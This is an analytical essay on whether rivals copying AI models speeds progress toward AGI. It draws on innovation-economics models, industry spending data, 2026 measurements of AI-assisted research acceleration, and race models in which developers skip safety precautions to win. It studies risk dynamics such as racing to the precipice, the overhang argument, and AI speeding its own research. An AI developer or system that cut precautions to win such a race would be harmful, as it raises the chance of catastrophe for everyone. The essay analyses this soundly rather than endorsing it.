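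| Average wait for a free copy | Breakthroughs per year, each level firm | Catch-ups per year from the follower's own research | Share of time the firms are level | Advances of the frontier per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free copying | 1.37 | 0.61 | 18% | 0.50 |
| One year | 0.71 | 0.20 | 46% | 0.65 |
| Three months | 0.24 | 0.03 | 89% | 0.43 |
| One month | 0.08 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.16 |

With a one-year wait before copying, each firm does much less research than it would without copying, but the frontier moves faster because the firms are level much more of the time. With a one-month wait, they are nearly always level, but neither has much reason to try to get ahead.

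With these numbers, progress is fastest when a free copy takes about nine months. That figure shouldn't be compared with the measured lags between AI developers, because it depends heavily on the invented cost of research. If research costs ten times as much, progress is fastest when a copy takes about two and a half years.

Aghion and colleagues also solved a version of their model in which a leader can get any number of steps ahead and keeps doing research. They chose settings that roughly matched the post-war American economy, with 2% growth and 2.5% of national income going to research. A little imitation usually raised growth, while near-instant imitation ended research by both leaders and followers. But when customers cared almost only about which product was better or cheaper, firms level with each other earned next to nothing, and even a little imitation could reduce growth. This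 may matter for AI, since a programmer can often switch from one company's model to another's by changing a few lines of code.

### What the evidence from other industries supports

The best-known test of these ideas, *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), followed 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U. Innovation peaked at a margin of around 5%, close to that of the median industry.

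A graph like this could mislead, because innovation also affects competition. A firm with a valuable invention can charge more, which makes its industry look less competitive. The researchers therefore used changes in competition that probably had little to do with innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the British monopolies regulator, and found the same shape.

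Their explanation is that competition pushes level firms to try to get ahead of each other but discourages followers, because a follower that catches up in a fiercely competitive industry earns very little. As competition increases, one of the level firms takes the lead sooner and followers take longer to catch up, so the industry spends more of its time with a discouraged follower. The data also fit this explanation, since the more competitive industries had wider productivity gaps between their best firm and the rest.

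Later studies have disagreed about the shape of the relationship between competition and innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen cite American data in which more competition went with less innovation, and Spanish data in which it went with more. Another study found a break in the original data around 1982, with a positive relationship before and none after. Griffith and Van Reenen still think the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", and that the relationship is positive more often than negative. Griffith helped write the 2005 paper, so she is partly judging her own work.

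All this evidence is about competition for customers, and only indirectly about copying. An industry can have thin margins without any copying, and a firm can keep healthy margins while rivals copy its products, for example because customers trust its brand. The claim that very fast copying stops research rests mainly on the theory. The claim is fairly safe in the extreme case where a firm makes no money from an advance, because the firm can't recover what it spent. It is much less certain how close AI is to that case.

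### Followers: copying, waiting and giving up

Because demonstrations and distillation make copying cheaper and less risky, some followers that would have stayed out will enter. But catching up earns little in itself. In the example, a follower that draws level earns 1 a year, while the leader loses 9, most of which goes to customers as lower prices. Followers want to draw level mainly because they are then one step away from earning 10. In the table, when there is no free copying, followers do a fair amount of research, mostly for the chance to lead afterwards. A follower with no hope of leading needs some other reason to catch up, such as a government that wants a domestic supplier or another business that can use the model.

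Cheap copying also tempts the follower to wait. If it can copy the leader's ability for free in three months, its own research gets it that ability at most three months sooner. In the table, the follower's research therefore falls by two-thirds when a free copy takes a year and by about 95% when it takes three months. This free-riding is a good plan for one follower, but if every developer waits for the others to do the expensive work, there is nothing to copy.

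In another group of models, known as patent races, a single prize goes to whoever finishes first. In the model that Loury published in 1979, each firm pays for its research at the outset, and it invests less when another competitor enters because its chance of winning has fallen. Lee and Wilde changed one assumption in 1980, so that firms pay as they go until somebody wins. Each firm then spends faster when another competitor enters, because a more crowded race makes still being in it tomorrow worth less compared with winning today. In both models the discovery comes sooner with more competitors, so both predict faster progress toward the prize if copying lets more developers enter.

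In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) pointed out that a contest is hardly a race if a firm's past research does nothing for its present chances, because no firm can pull ahead. They studied races in which past work counts. In these races, a follower drops out unless it has some way to jump ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. The leader can watch the follower and speed up whenever the follower does, so the follower expects to spend a great deal and still come second. Once the follower drops out, the leader can slow down.

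In 1987, Harris and Vickers, two of the economists who later worked on the step-by-step model, added luck to a model of a race and reached a milder result. In their model, the follower keeps going but tries less hard than the leader, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

These results suggest one of the more convincing ways copying could increase the incentive to work toward AGI. A developer that is three years behind and has no way to catch up might reasonably stop trying. If distillation and published papers let it get within six months of the leader, it has a reason to continue, and the leader risks losing its lead if it slows down. This requires that the follower have some chance of overtaking the leader.

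That prospect depends heavily on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Such followers can stay close by imitating, but they have far less computing for the experiments needed to take the lead. They may therefore do more to reduce the leader's profits than to threaten its chance of reaching AGI first. Larger companies like Google or Meta can afford both to copy and to explore.

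### How well the theory fits AI companies

Fast copying is more discouraging in AI than in other industries because a developer pays for training before the model earns anything, and the cost of training a leading model has risen enormously since GPT-3. As in the example, a more expensive step needs a longer lead or a bigger market to recover its cost. If training costs keep rising while followers take the same time to catch up, the leader needs the market to grow fast enough that each short lead is worth more than the last.

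Other advantages protect the leader even after someone has copied its model. AI companies earn much of their money by running models for customers, which takes chips, data centres, sales staff and a reputation for reliability. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj call these complementary assets. They treat them, along with a company's ability to keep control of the knowledge it creates, as the two main influences on competition in generative AI. In an earlier draft, they predicted that tight control over complementary assets would probably leave the market to a few firms. According to an OECD policy brief, competition in foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products) has been lively so far, though the brief also warns of structural risks elsewhere in the industry.

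Complementary assets reduce both what a leader loses when it is copied and what it gains by moving ahead again. Suppose a copied leader still earns 6 a year because the follower lacks the chips to serve most of the leader's customers. The copy then costs the leader 4 a year instead of 9, but the next step also wins back only 4, so the leader has less reason to hurry. The size of the effect probably differs between uses. Someone who wants help with routine emails may be happy with a cheap imitation, while a bank that uses AI to find security flaws may pay a great deal for a slightly better model.

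A leader can also respond to the threat of copying by making it harder for customers to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a developer that starts with no competitor and later faces an entrant. Its customer is a company that adapts the model for a particular use and gets better at this with experience. As competition approaches, the developer may stop charging a high fee for a fully open model and instead restrict openness to make switching to the entrant less attractive. This works less well if the customer's experience carries over to the entrant's model. A developer that can keep its customers this way is under less pressure to outdo its rivals through research.

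*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) links a company's decision to publish its model to the size of its lead over open alternatives. When the lead is small, publishing may be profitable because the company can use the improvements that outside developers make. When the lead is large, the company does better keeping its model closed, and may even gain from making the open alternatives less efficient. On this account, developers are least likely to publish the models that their followers could learn the most from.

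Some companies give away models that cost a great deal to build. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness are less than half its immediate costs. The companies must therefore be counting on longer-term advantages. Widespread copying is part of their plan, so it doesn't simply deprive them of the reward for innovating.

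*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe. If every laboratory publishes its findings on AI capabilities immediately, the opposite extreme from secrecy, none can get ahead, so none gains a commercial advantage from hurrying. This result matches the zero in the worked example. Gan notes that real open releases are much less complete, because they come late and laboratories keep some of their research private.

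#### Models that stay inside the company

A leader doesn't have to sell its best model. In one variant of their work, Aghion and colleagues let firms shelve an innovation so that followers could not learn from it. Firms well ahead sometimes did this, but a firm whose latest innovation put it only one step ahead never did, because it needed the profit.

Unlike a manufacturer's shelved product, an unreleased AI model can be valuable to its developer, which can use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Rivals can't distil a model they have no access to, so the copying lag begins only when the developer releases it. If copying after release is very fast, the developer has a stronger reason to keep its best model to itself for a while and use it to speed up research. But waiting means giving up revenue that the developer may need to pay for its chips.

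Rapid copying might remove much of the profit from selling each AI improvement but leave the value of using it, which weakens the argument that copying would remove the incentive to improve AI. Keeping improvements internal also makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's progress. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when companies can hide their internal progress for longer, each can build a larger lead before its competitor can respond.

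#### Developers who want AGI for its own sake

In the economic models, companies seek profit, but some AI developers also have other goals. A founder who mainly wants to influence how AGI turns out, the reason OpenAI gave for staying at the cutting edge, may continue even if each new AI model loses money. Copying could make such a founder hurry more, because a close follower threatens that influence as well as the income.

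The effect of copying on research incentives also depends heavily on whether AGI would be easy to copy. If followers could reproduce it within months, getting there first would bring a short lead like any other. But if a developer believes the first AGI would improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up, copies of today's products would not reduce the reward it expects for reaching AGI first. The situation would then look more like a patent race, in which a closer follower makes everyone work harder.

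Misjudging one's own chances has a similar effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. A founder who expects a two-year lead will invest accordingly, even if rivals need only six months to catch up.

The founder still has to find the money. Schumpeter argued that competition reduces the reward for innovation, and he thought it also left firms with less to spend on research. Griffith and Van Reenen note that this second effect shouldn't matter if a firm with a good idea can borrow or sell shares, and AI companies have raised very large sums from investors. But most investors want a return. If they come to expect rivals to copy each new model within months, they will keep funding frontier research only if they believe the company can still make money from serving customers or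 is close to something its rivals can't copy.

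## Whether efforts to copy have sped up work toward AGI

Investors have so far kept funding frontier AI, and spending on it has grown through several waves of copying. These waves followed three striking demonstrations: GPT-3 in May 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Rivals reacted differently each time, and only part of the money went into work toward AGI.

### After GPT-3

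Jones had expected Google, Facebook and others to start much bigger projects within months. The first to announce models of about GPT-3's size were less obvious companies: China's Huawei (200 billion parameters, April 2021), South Korea's Naver (204 billion, May) and Israel's AI21 Labs (178 billion, August). Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters in October.

In 2020 one commentator suggested that Google and DeepMind seemed uninterested because Google's own researchers wanted results they could soon use in products, while DeepMind expected to reach AGI by working out the brain's components one at a time. In the commentator's view, neither believed that making a simple model bigger would get them very far. By 2022 the commentator thought both had moved enormously toward believing it would. Gopher suggests that DeepMind had changed its approach well before then.

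Little money went into copying GPT-3. If computing for each of the 13 models that roughly matched it by September 2022 had cost as much as for OpenAI's whole project, about $49 million, the total would have been around $640 million, or about 2% of what Google alone was spending on research each year. GPT-3 probably had a larger effect by changing researchers' minds about which route to take to AGI. That change brought AGI closer if bigger language models are the faster route, but may have delayed it if DeepMind's earlier plan was better.

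### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model was only modestly better than what OpenAI already sold to programmers, but anyone could talk to it for free, and one bank estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Google already had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but had not turned it into a popular product.

In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Two days later its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed a factual mistake in an advertisement for Bard.

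Most of this was competition over products, but on 20 April Google also merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been training separate language models and competing for the same chips. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI. The groups' first joint family of models, Gemini, appeared in December 2023. The merger is better evidence than Bard that work toward general capability sped up, because it changed how Google did research and ended some duplicated work.

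Other companies backed OpenAI's competitors. In September 2023, for instance, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Developers also rushed to buy chips. Nvidia's sales to data centres rose from $3.6 billion in the quarter ending in January 2023 to $18.4 billion a year later.

### After R1

R1 initially frightened investors, who feared that if a Chinese company could match o1 so cheaply, the world might need far fewer chips. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss of any company.

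The companies that buy the chips were less alarmed. On 4 February Alphabet said it would spend $75 billion on capital equipment that year, up from $53 billion in 2024. Two days later Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. The companies must have made most of these plans before they heard of R1, so the announcements are weak evidence that R1 increased spending, but they do show that it did not deter the buyers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because engines became worth using for more things.

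After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January and let people use it for free. But Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so R1 can have brought the release forward by a few days at most. The reaction was clearer at companies that were trying to catch up. Meta reportedly set up four groups of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, and in February Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years.

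A follower with plenty of chips can also put pressure on a leader. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. The company postponed work on advertising and shopping to focus on improving ChatGPT, and released GPT-5.2 within days. The competition moved staff from side businesses to the main model.

### What the money was for

The largest sums come from the big technology companies. The table shows the capital spending they report each year, in billions of dollars. The 2026 figures are the plans the companies announced at the start of that year.

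| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 131 | about 200 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 |

The total fell in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, partly because Amazon was building fewer warehouses after the pandemic and partly because data centres take years to plan and build. Nvidia's sales show that the companies' purchases that year were increasingly for AI. In 2025, Alphabet and Amazon each spent far more than they had planned in February. Alphabet attributed its increases largely to demand from cloud customers.

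Much of this equipment is used to serve customers, not to do research. Google's systems processed 480 trillion tokens a month in April 2025, about fifty times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI, a frontier laboratory, divides its spending differently. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of models it released.

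Some of the money is openly for AGI or something beyond it. In June 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users, Meta paid $14.3 billion for about half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in autumn 2026, it told investors that AI might soon dramatically speed up its own progress, as Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

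Companies can also switch easily between serving customers and doing research, because the same chips can do both. A company that bought chips because a rival's chatbot was winning customers can use them for experiments when customer demand is low, or to run its own AI agents that write code for the next model. Spending on products therefore helps AGI research somewhat, even when nobody intended it to.

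### Methods that flow back, and work done twice

Followers also contribute methods. While trying to catch up with GPT-3, DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large, and developers everywhere soon used this finding. DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory a model uses during long conversations, along with much of its code for training and running large models efficiently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's engineering was new. He also argued that companies usually respond to cheaper training by spending more on it, because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them.

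Leaders rarely disclose their methods, so it is hard to tell how much they take from their followers. The combined effect of published improvements is easier to measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public training recipes and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, for a combined reduction of about 44-fold. Leaders, followers and universities all contributed to these improvements, so only part of the saving comes from followers. The experiment also used only about a ten-millionth of the computation that California sets as its frontier threshold, and some methods behave differently at full scale.

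These gains have to be weighed against the work that several teams duplicate. If a leader and four followers each have 200 researchers, and every follower assigns 70% of them to reproducing the leader's last model, 440 people are left doing original research (200 at the leader and 60 at each follower). The race has cut original research by more than half if all 1,000 were doing it before, but has more than doubled it if the followers' 800 previously worked on search engines and advertising.

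The example understates the value of copying in one respect, since people who reproduce a model learn how to build the next one. DeepMind's team matched GPT-3 and then corrected a mistake that OpenAI had also made. But nobody knows what the staff at Google, Meta or Alibaba would have worked on if they had not been copying.

### Compared with what?

The 2020 debate used as its baseline a world without OpenAI but with its researchers. Other baselines are also reasonable, such as a world where OpenAI has slightly more money or slightly fewer staff, and they may give different answers. For example, losing any one of an organisation's current employees might make things worse, even if it couldn't usefully hire anyone else.

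Indirect effects make it even harder to judge how much one lab or system sped up work toward AGI. OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to DeepMind, so a full account of DeepMind's effect on AI would have to include everything OpenAI did. DeepSeek built R1 in response to OpenAI's o1, so one could attribute the panic on Wall Street to either company or to both. Tracing causes further back lets one attribute more of today's progress to a single early demonstration, but it also makes the attribution less meaningful.

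A few people have tried to estimate how much one competitor sped up work toward AGI. In an online exchange in 2023, a commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had brought AGI three to five months closer. The commenter reasoned that hardly anyone else was near OpenAI's level, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer to release ChatGPT and GPT-4. The commenter considered this estimate a minimum, because earlier products bring earlier investment and AI then helps to build more AI.

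The other participant, who had written the strategy essay under discussion, thought it was a big leap to conclude that releasing a product earlier meant reaching AGI earlier. The underlying research would have continued if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, and the companies already in the field had enough money to go at nearly full speed. The effect on investment depends on what investors respond to. If the launch of ChatGPT itself prompted them to invest, launching three months earlier brought their money in three months earlier. If they respond to how good the best models are, many would have invested when GPT-4 appeared, whether or not they had seen ChatGPT. The writer thought the truth was somewhere in between. Without ChatGPT, governments would also have taken notice later, which matters to anyone who hopes that regulation will slow AI down.

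The three-to-five-month figure is an informed guess by a commenter who followed the industry closely. It rests mostly on the assumption that fear of Anthropic determined OpenAI's release dates, for which the commenter had no inside evidence. Another guess, similar in size, is that GPT-3 brought forward language-model work at Google and DeepMind by six months. The two estimates cannot be added together because they use different baselines and the second covers only language models.

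#### The overhang argument

Some people at OpenAI argued in its early years that speeding up might even be safer, because it would reduce the "overhang", the stock of easy progress that nobody has yet used. Suppose developers can afford a $1 billion training run, but the largest so far cost $10 million. A company convinced that a larger run was worthwhile could then multiply its spending by a hundred in a single step, and nobody would have had a chance to study the models in between. If developers increase their spending earlier and more gradually, they use up the easy gains in public, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

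One participant in the 2020 debate compared the risk in existing methods to uranium that was already lying around and that OpenAI was refining in microgram quantities. In this participant's view, the worst outcome would be for researchers to solve all the hard problems first and leave the easy step of scaling up until last.

The usual reply is that early scaling also brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time to make them safe. Shortly before GPT-4 appeared, a former OpenAI researcher compared the two effects. The researcher thought the overhang effect was real and outweighed the loss of all the direct work that safety researchers would have done with the extra time, but that other harms of hurrying, such as giving the safety community less time to grow, were larger still. The researcher concluded that the arguments for speeding up had been wrong, and suspected that people at OpenAI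 had believed them partly because they wanted to.

The overhang argument gives little support to copying. A follower that builds another GPT-3 at the same size only repeats easy progress that OpenAI had already made, so it doesn't reduce the overhang. It only increases the number of organisations able to take the next step. The argument also depends on the stock of chips being fairly fixed. Investment after ChatGPT paid for new data centres and led manufacturers to expand, so the computing power available for a sudden jump grew along with the models.

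### The acceleration measured in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025 and had now reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

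METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months. The faster pace was already visible early in the year, when *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the computation for reinforcement learning from a low starting point and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their budgets. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

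Progress on a different measure, pretraining loss, sped up later and more abruptly. Pretraining loss is the penalty from the distillation formula, averaged over the tokens of a text the model has not seen before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the probability a typical model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February and by about 17% a year afterwards.

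The loss figures leave out everything that happens after pre-training, as Kaplan (2026) emphasised in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when Anthropic published its own curve. For example, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released during its code red, had a loss close to that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Whatever OpenAI achieved during the code red therefore had little to do with better pre-training.

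The sudden improvement in 2026 may have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. It may then have solved the problem, applied two years of human research at once, and used the spare computing power that had built up. That would itself be a small overhang. The graph may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI acknowledged measuring the loss on a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

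Progress on broader capability indices did not speed up in 2026 as progress on loss did. METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could get much better at predicting text without a matching gain on tasks that require long reasoning.

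### How much rivalry explains

Only one leading company, Anthropic, has let outsiders examine why it sped up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators studied internal records and interviewed staff. Their central estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The investigators thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase.

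Doubling overall progress this way takes a great deal of help from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, treats capability as the product of training computation and the efficiency with which a company uses it, so overall progress is the sum of their growth rates. Suppose each was growing by 1 unit a year. Doubling the total from 2 to 4 while computation still grows by 1 requires efficiency to grow by 3, three times as fast as before. Finding efficiency improvements takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same computing power requires nine times the labour.

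Cotra's range for the extra labour at the start is four to nine times. The figure must be higher by now, perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. These estimates depend on a very simple model, and people tend to misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

If METR is right, most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic has a more direct cause than rivalry. But outsiders can check only limited evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so its concern about being copied has also made the effects of copying harder to study.

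The public data also fit an explanation in which copying matters more. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. No company has sped up twice. Anthropic might therefore have followed OpenAI, making the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later. Since Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI to begin with, it then caught up and took the lead.

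Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. On three of four measures, progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models think for longer. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks that some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. AI-assisted research could still have contributed a lot, because its effect could have begun just as the gains from reinforcement learning arrived.

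There are also reasons to doubt that AI is ready to take over research altogether. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times those that OpenAI's models managed in practice, and 41 times those that Google's managed. Faster coding and experiments still help a laboratory, but these results make the higher estimates of extra labour harder to believe.

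The effects of rivalry, computing power and AI-assisted research can't be separated and added up, because rivalry works largely through the other two. Competition was one reason Google, Meta and others bought more chips, and it gives every laboratory a reason to use its best model on its own research. The timing suggests that competition alone was not enough to speed up progress. Rivals were already competing hard in 2023, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly improving, and the measured accelerations came with new training methods and, at Anthropic, apparently with AI that could do a useful share of the research. Without competition, developers would probably have reached these methods later, but the evidence allows little more precision than the existing guesses, which put the effect of a single rival at a few months.

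Copying may matter more from now on than it did before 2025. Anthropic says Chinese distillers mostly targeted Claude's skills in programming, reasoning and software tool use, which an AI also needs to help with research. A follower that copies these skills gets a product to sell and a faster way to run its own experiments. The speedup would depend on its supply of chips, since in Cotra's model extra labour achieves less and less when the computing power for experiments stays the same.

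## Why racing can lower or raise spending on safety

Even if copying brings AGI closer by only a few months, it could make AGI more dangerous, because a developer with a rival close behind may take fewer precautions. The best-known models of this choice predict less safety when rivals are close or numerous. But these models assume that safety work slows a developer down and earns it nothing, which is often untrue.

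### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

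A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing to a rival that does no harm. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without being hostile to its rivals, for instance if it would lose all its customers to the winner.

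Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the follower trails the leader by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat. It then gets 1 − e with probability s, so it expects s(1 − e). Or it can overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. For that, its own safety must be just below s − Δ, and since this is also its chance of getting 1, it expects almost s − Δ. The follower accepts defeat if

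s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. The paper gives the same formula.

With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower expects a payoff of 0.2 from losing and slightly less than 0.2 from winning, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower would expect 0.25 from losing but nearly 0.3 from winning, and would overtake. If the follower copies enough of the leader's methods to halve the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

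Copying doesn't always have this effect in the model. If the gap is larger than e, the leader takes every precaution, so halving a gap of 1.2 to 0.6 changes nothing when e is 0.5. Only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters, so ten companies far behind can copy the leader without affecting its precautions, as long as none of them passes the present runner-up. The gap also matters only at the end of the race. On this account, a company that copied GPT-3 in 2022 makes AGI more dangerous only if copying helps it to be close behind when someone is about to build AGI.

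Copying may also reduce enmity, because losing matters less if the loser can reproduce the winner's AGI within a few months. Suppose copying halves enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.25 and the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. The leader's safety is then 0.4, the same as without copying. So copying harms safety most when followers can copy today's systems but expect to be unable to copy AGI.

The model can't show how large the effect is for real companies. It measures the gap between teams by how much precaution a follower would have to skip to catch up, and nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lag into that measure. The teams in the model also choose their precautions only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that this leaves out how developers might watch each other and slow down together.

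### More teams and more information

Copying can bring more teams into the race and narrow the gap between those already in it. Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Differences in skill usually decide the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can easily win by skipping precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas for μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

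| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When the teams know everything, extra teams increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the best two. That gap averages a third of a point with two teams and a sixth of a point with five. When the teams know nothing, extra teams increase the danger because each team has less reason to be careful. One of five equal teams has only a 20% chance of winning, so its own carelessness will probably never matter, but skipping a precaution improves its chances as much as it would in a race between two.

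One exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is 4. Going from two teams to five then reduces the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

According to the paper's abstract, the danger grows as teams learn more about themselves and each other. The table only partly supports this, since the middle row is worse than the bottom one, which the paper acknowledges can happen when enmity and μ are low. Complete ignorance is always the safest case. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Demonstrations and published test scores have since moved the leading companies toward the bottom row, although each still knows more about its own unreleased models than its rivals do.

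### Taking risks round after round

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a longer race in which two teams compete over many rounds. The faster team in each round earns a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Teams share these rewards if they tie. A safe team pays a cost every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed v, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The chance of a setback is p for a team that is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time.

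The numbers they used give a good idea of the problem. The prize is 10,000, a safe team needs 100 rounds to finish, and an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast. Take p to be 60% and ignore the small benefits and costs of single rounds:

- **Both teams are safe.** They share the prize after 100 rounds, so each averages 50 a round.
- **Both are unsafe.** They share it after 67 rounds, which would be worth 75 a round to each, but the risk of a setback reduces this to 30.
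- **Only one is unsafe.** It takes the whole prize after 67 rounds and averages 60 a round even after allowing for setbacks. The safe team gets almost nothing.

Both teams would do better if both were safe, but each can gain by being unsafe, so they are likely to end up with 30 instead of 50.

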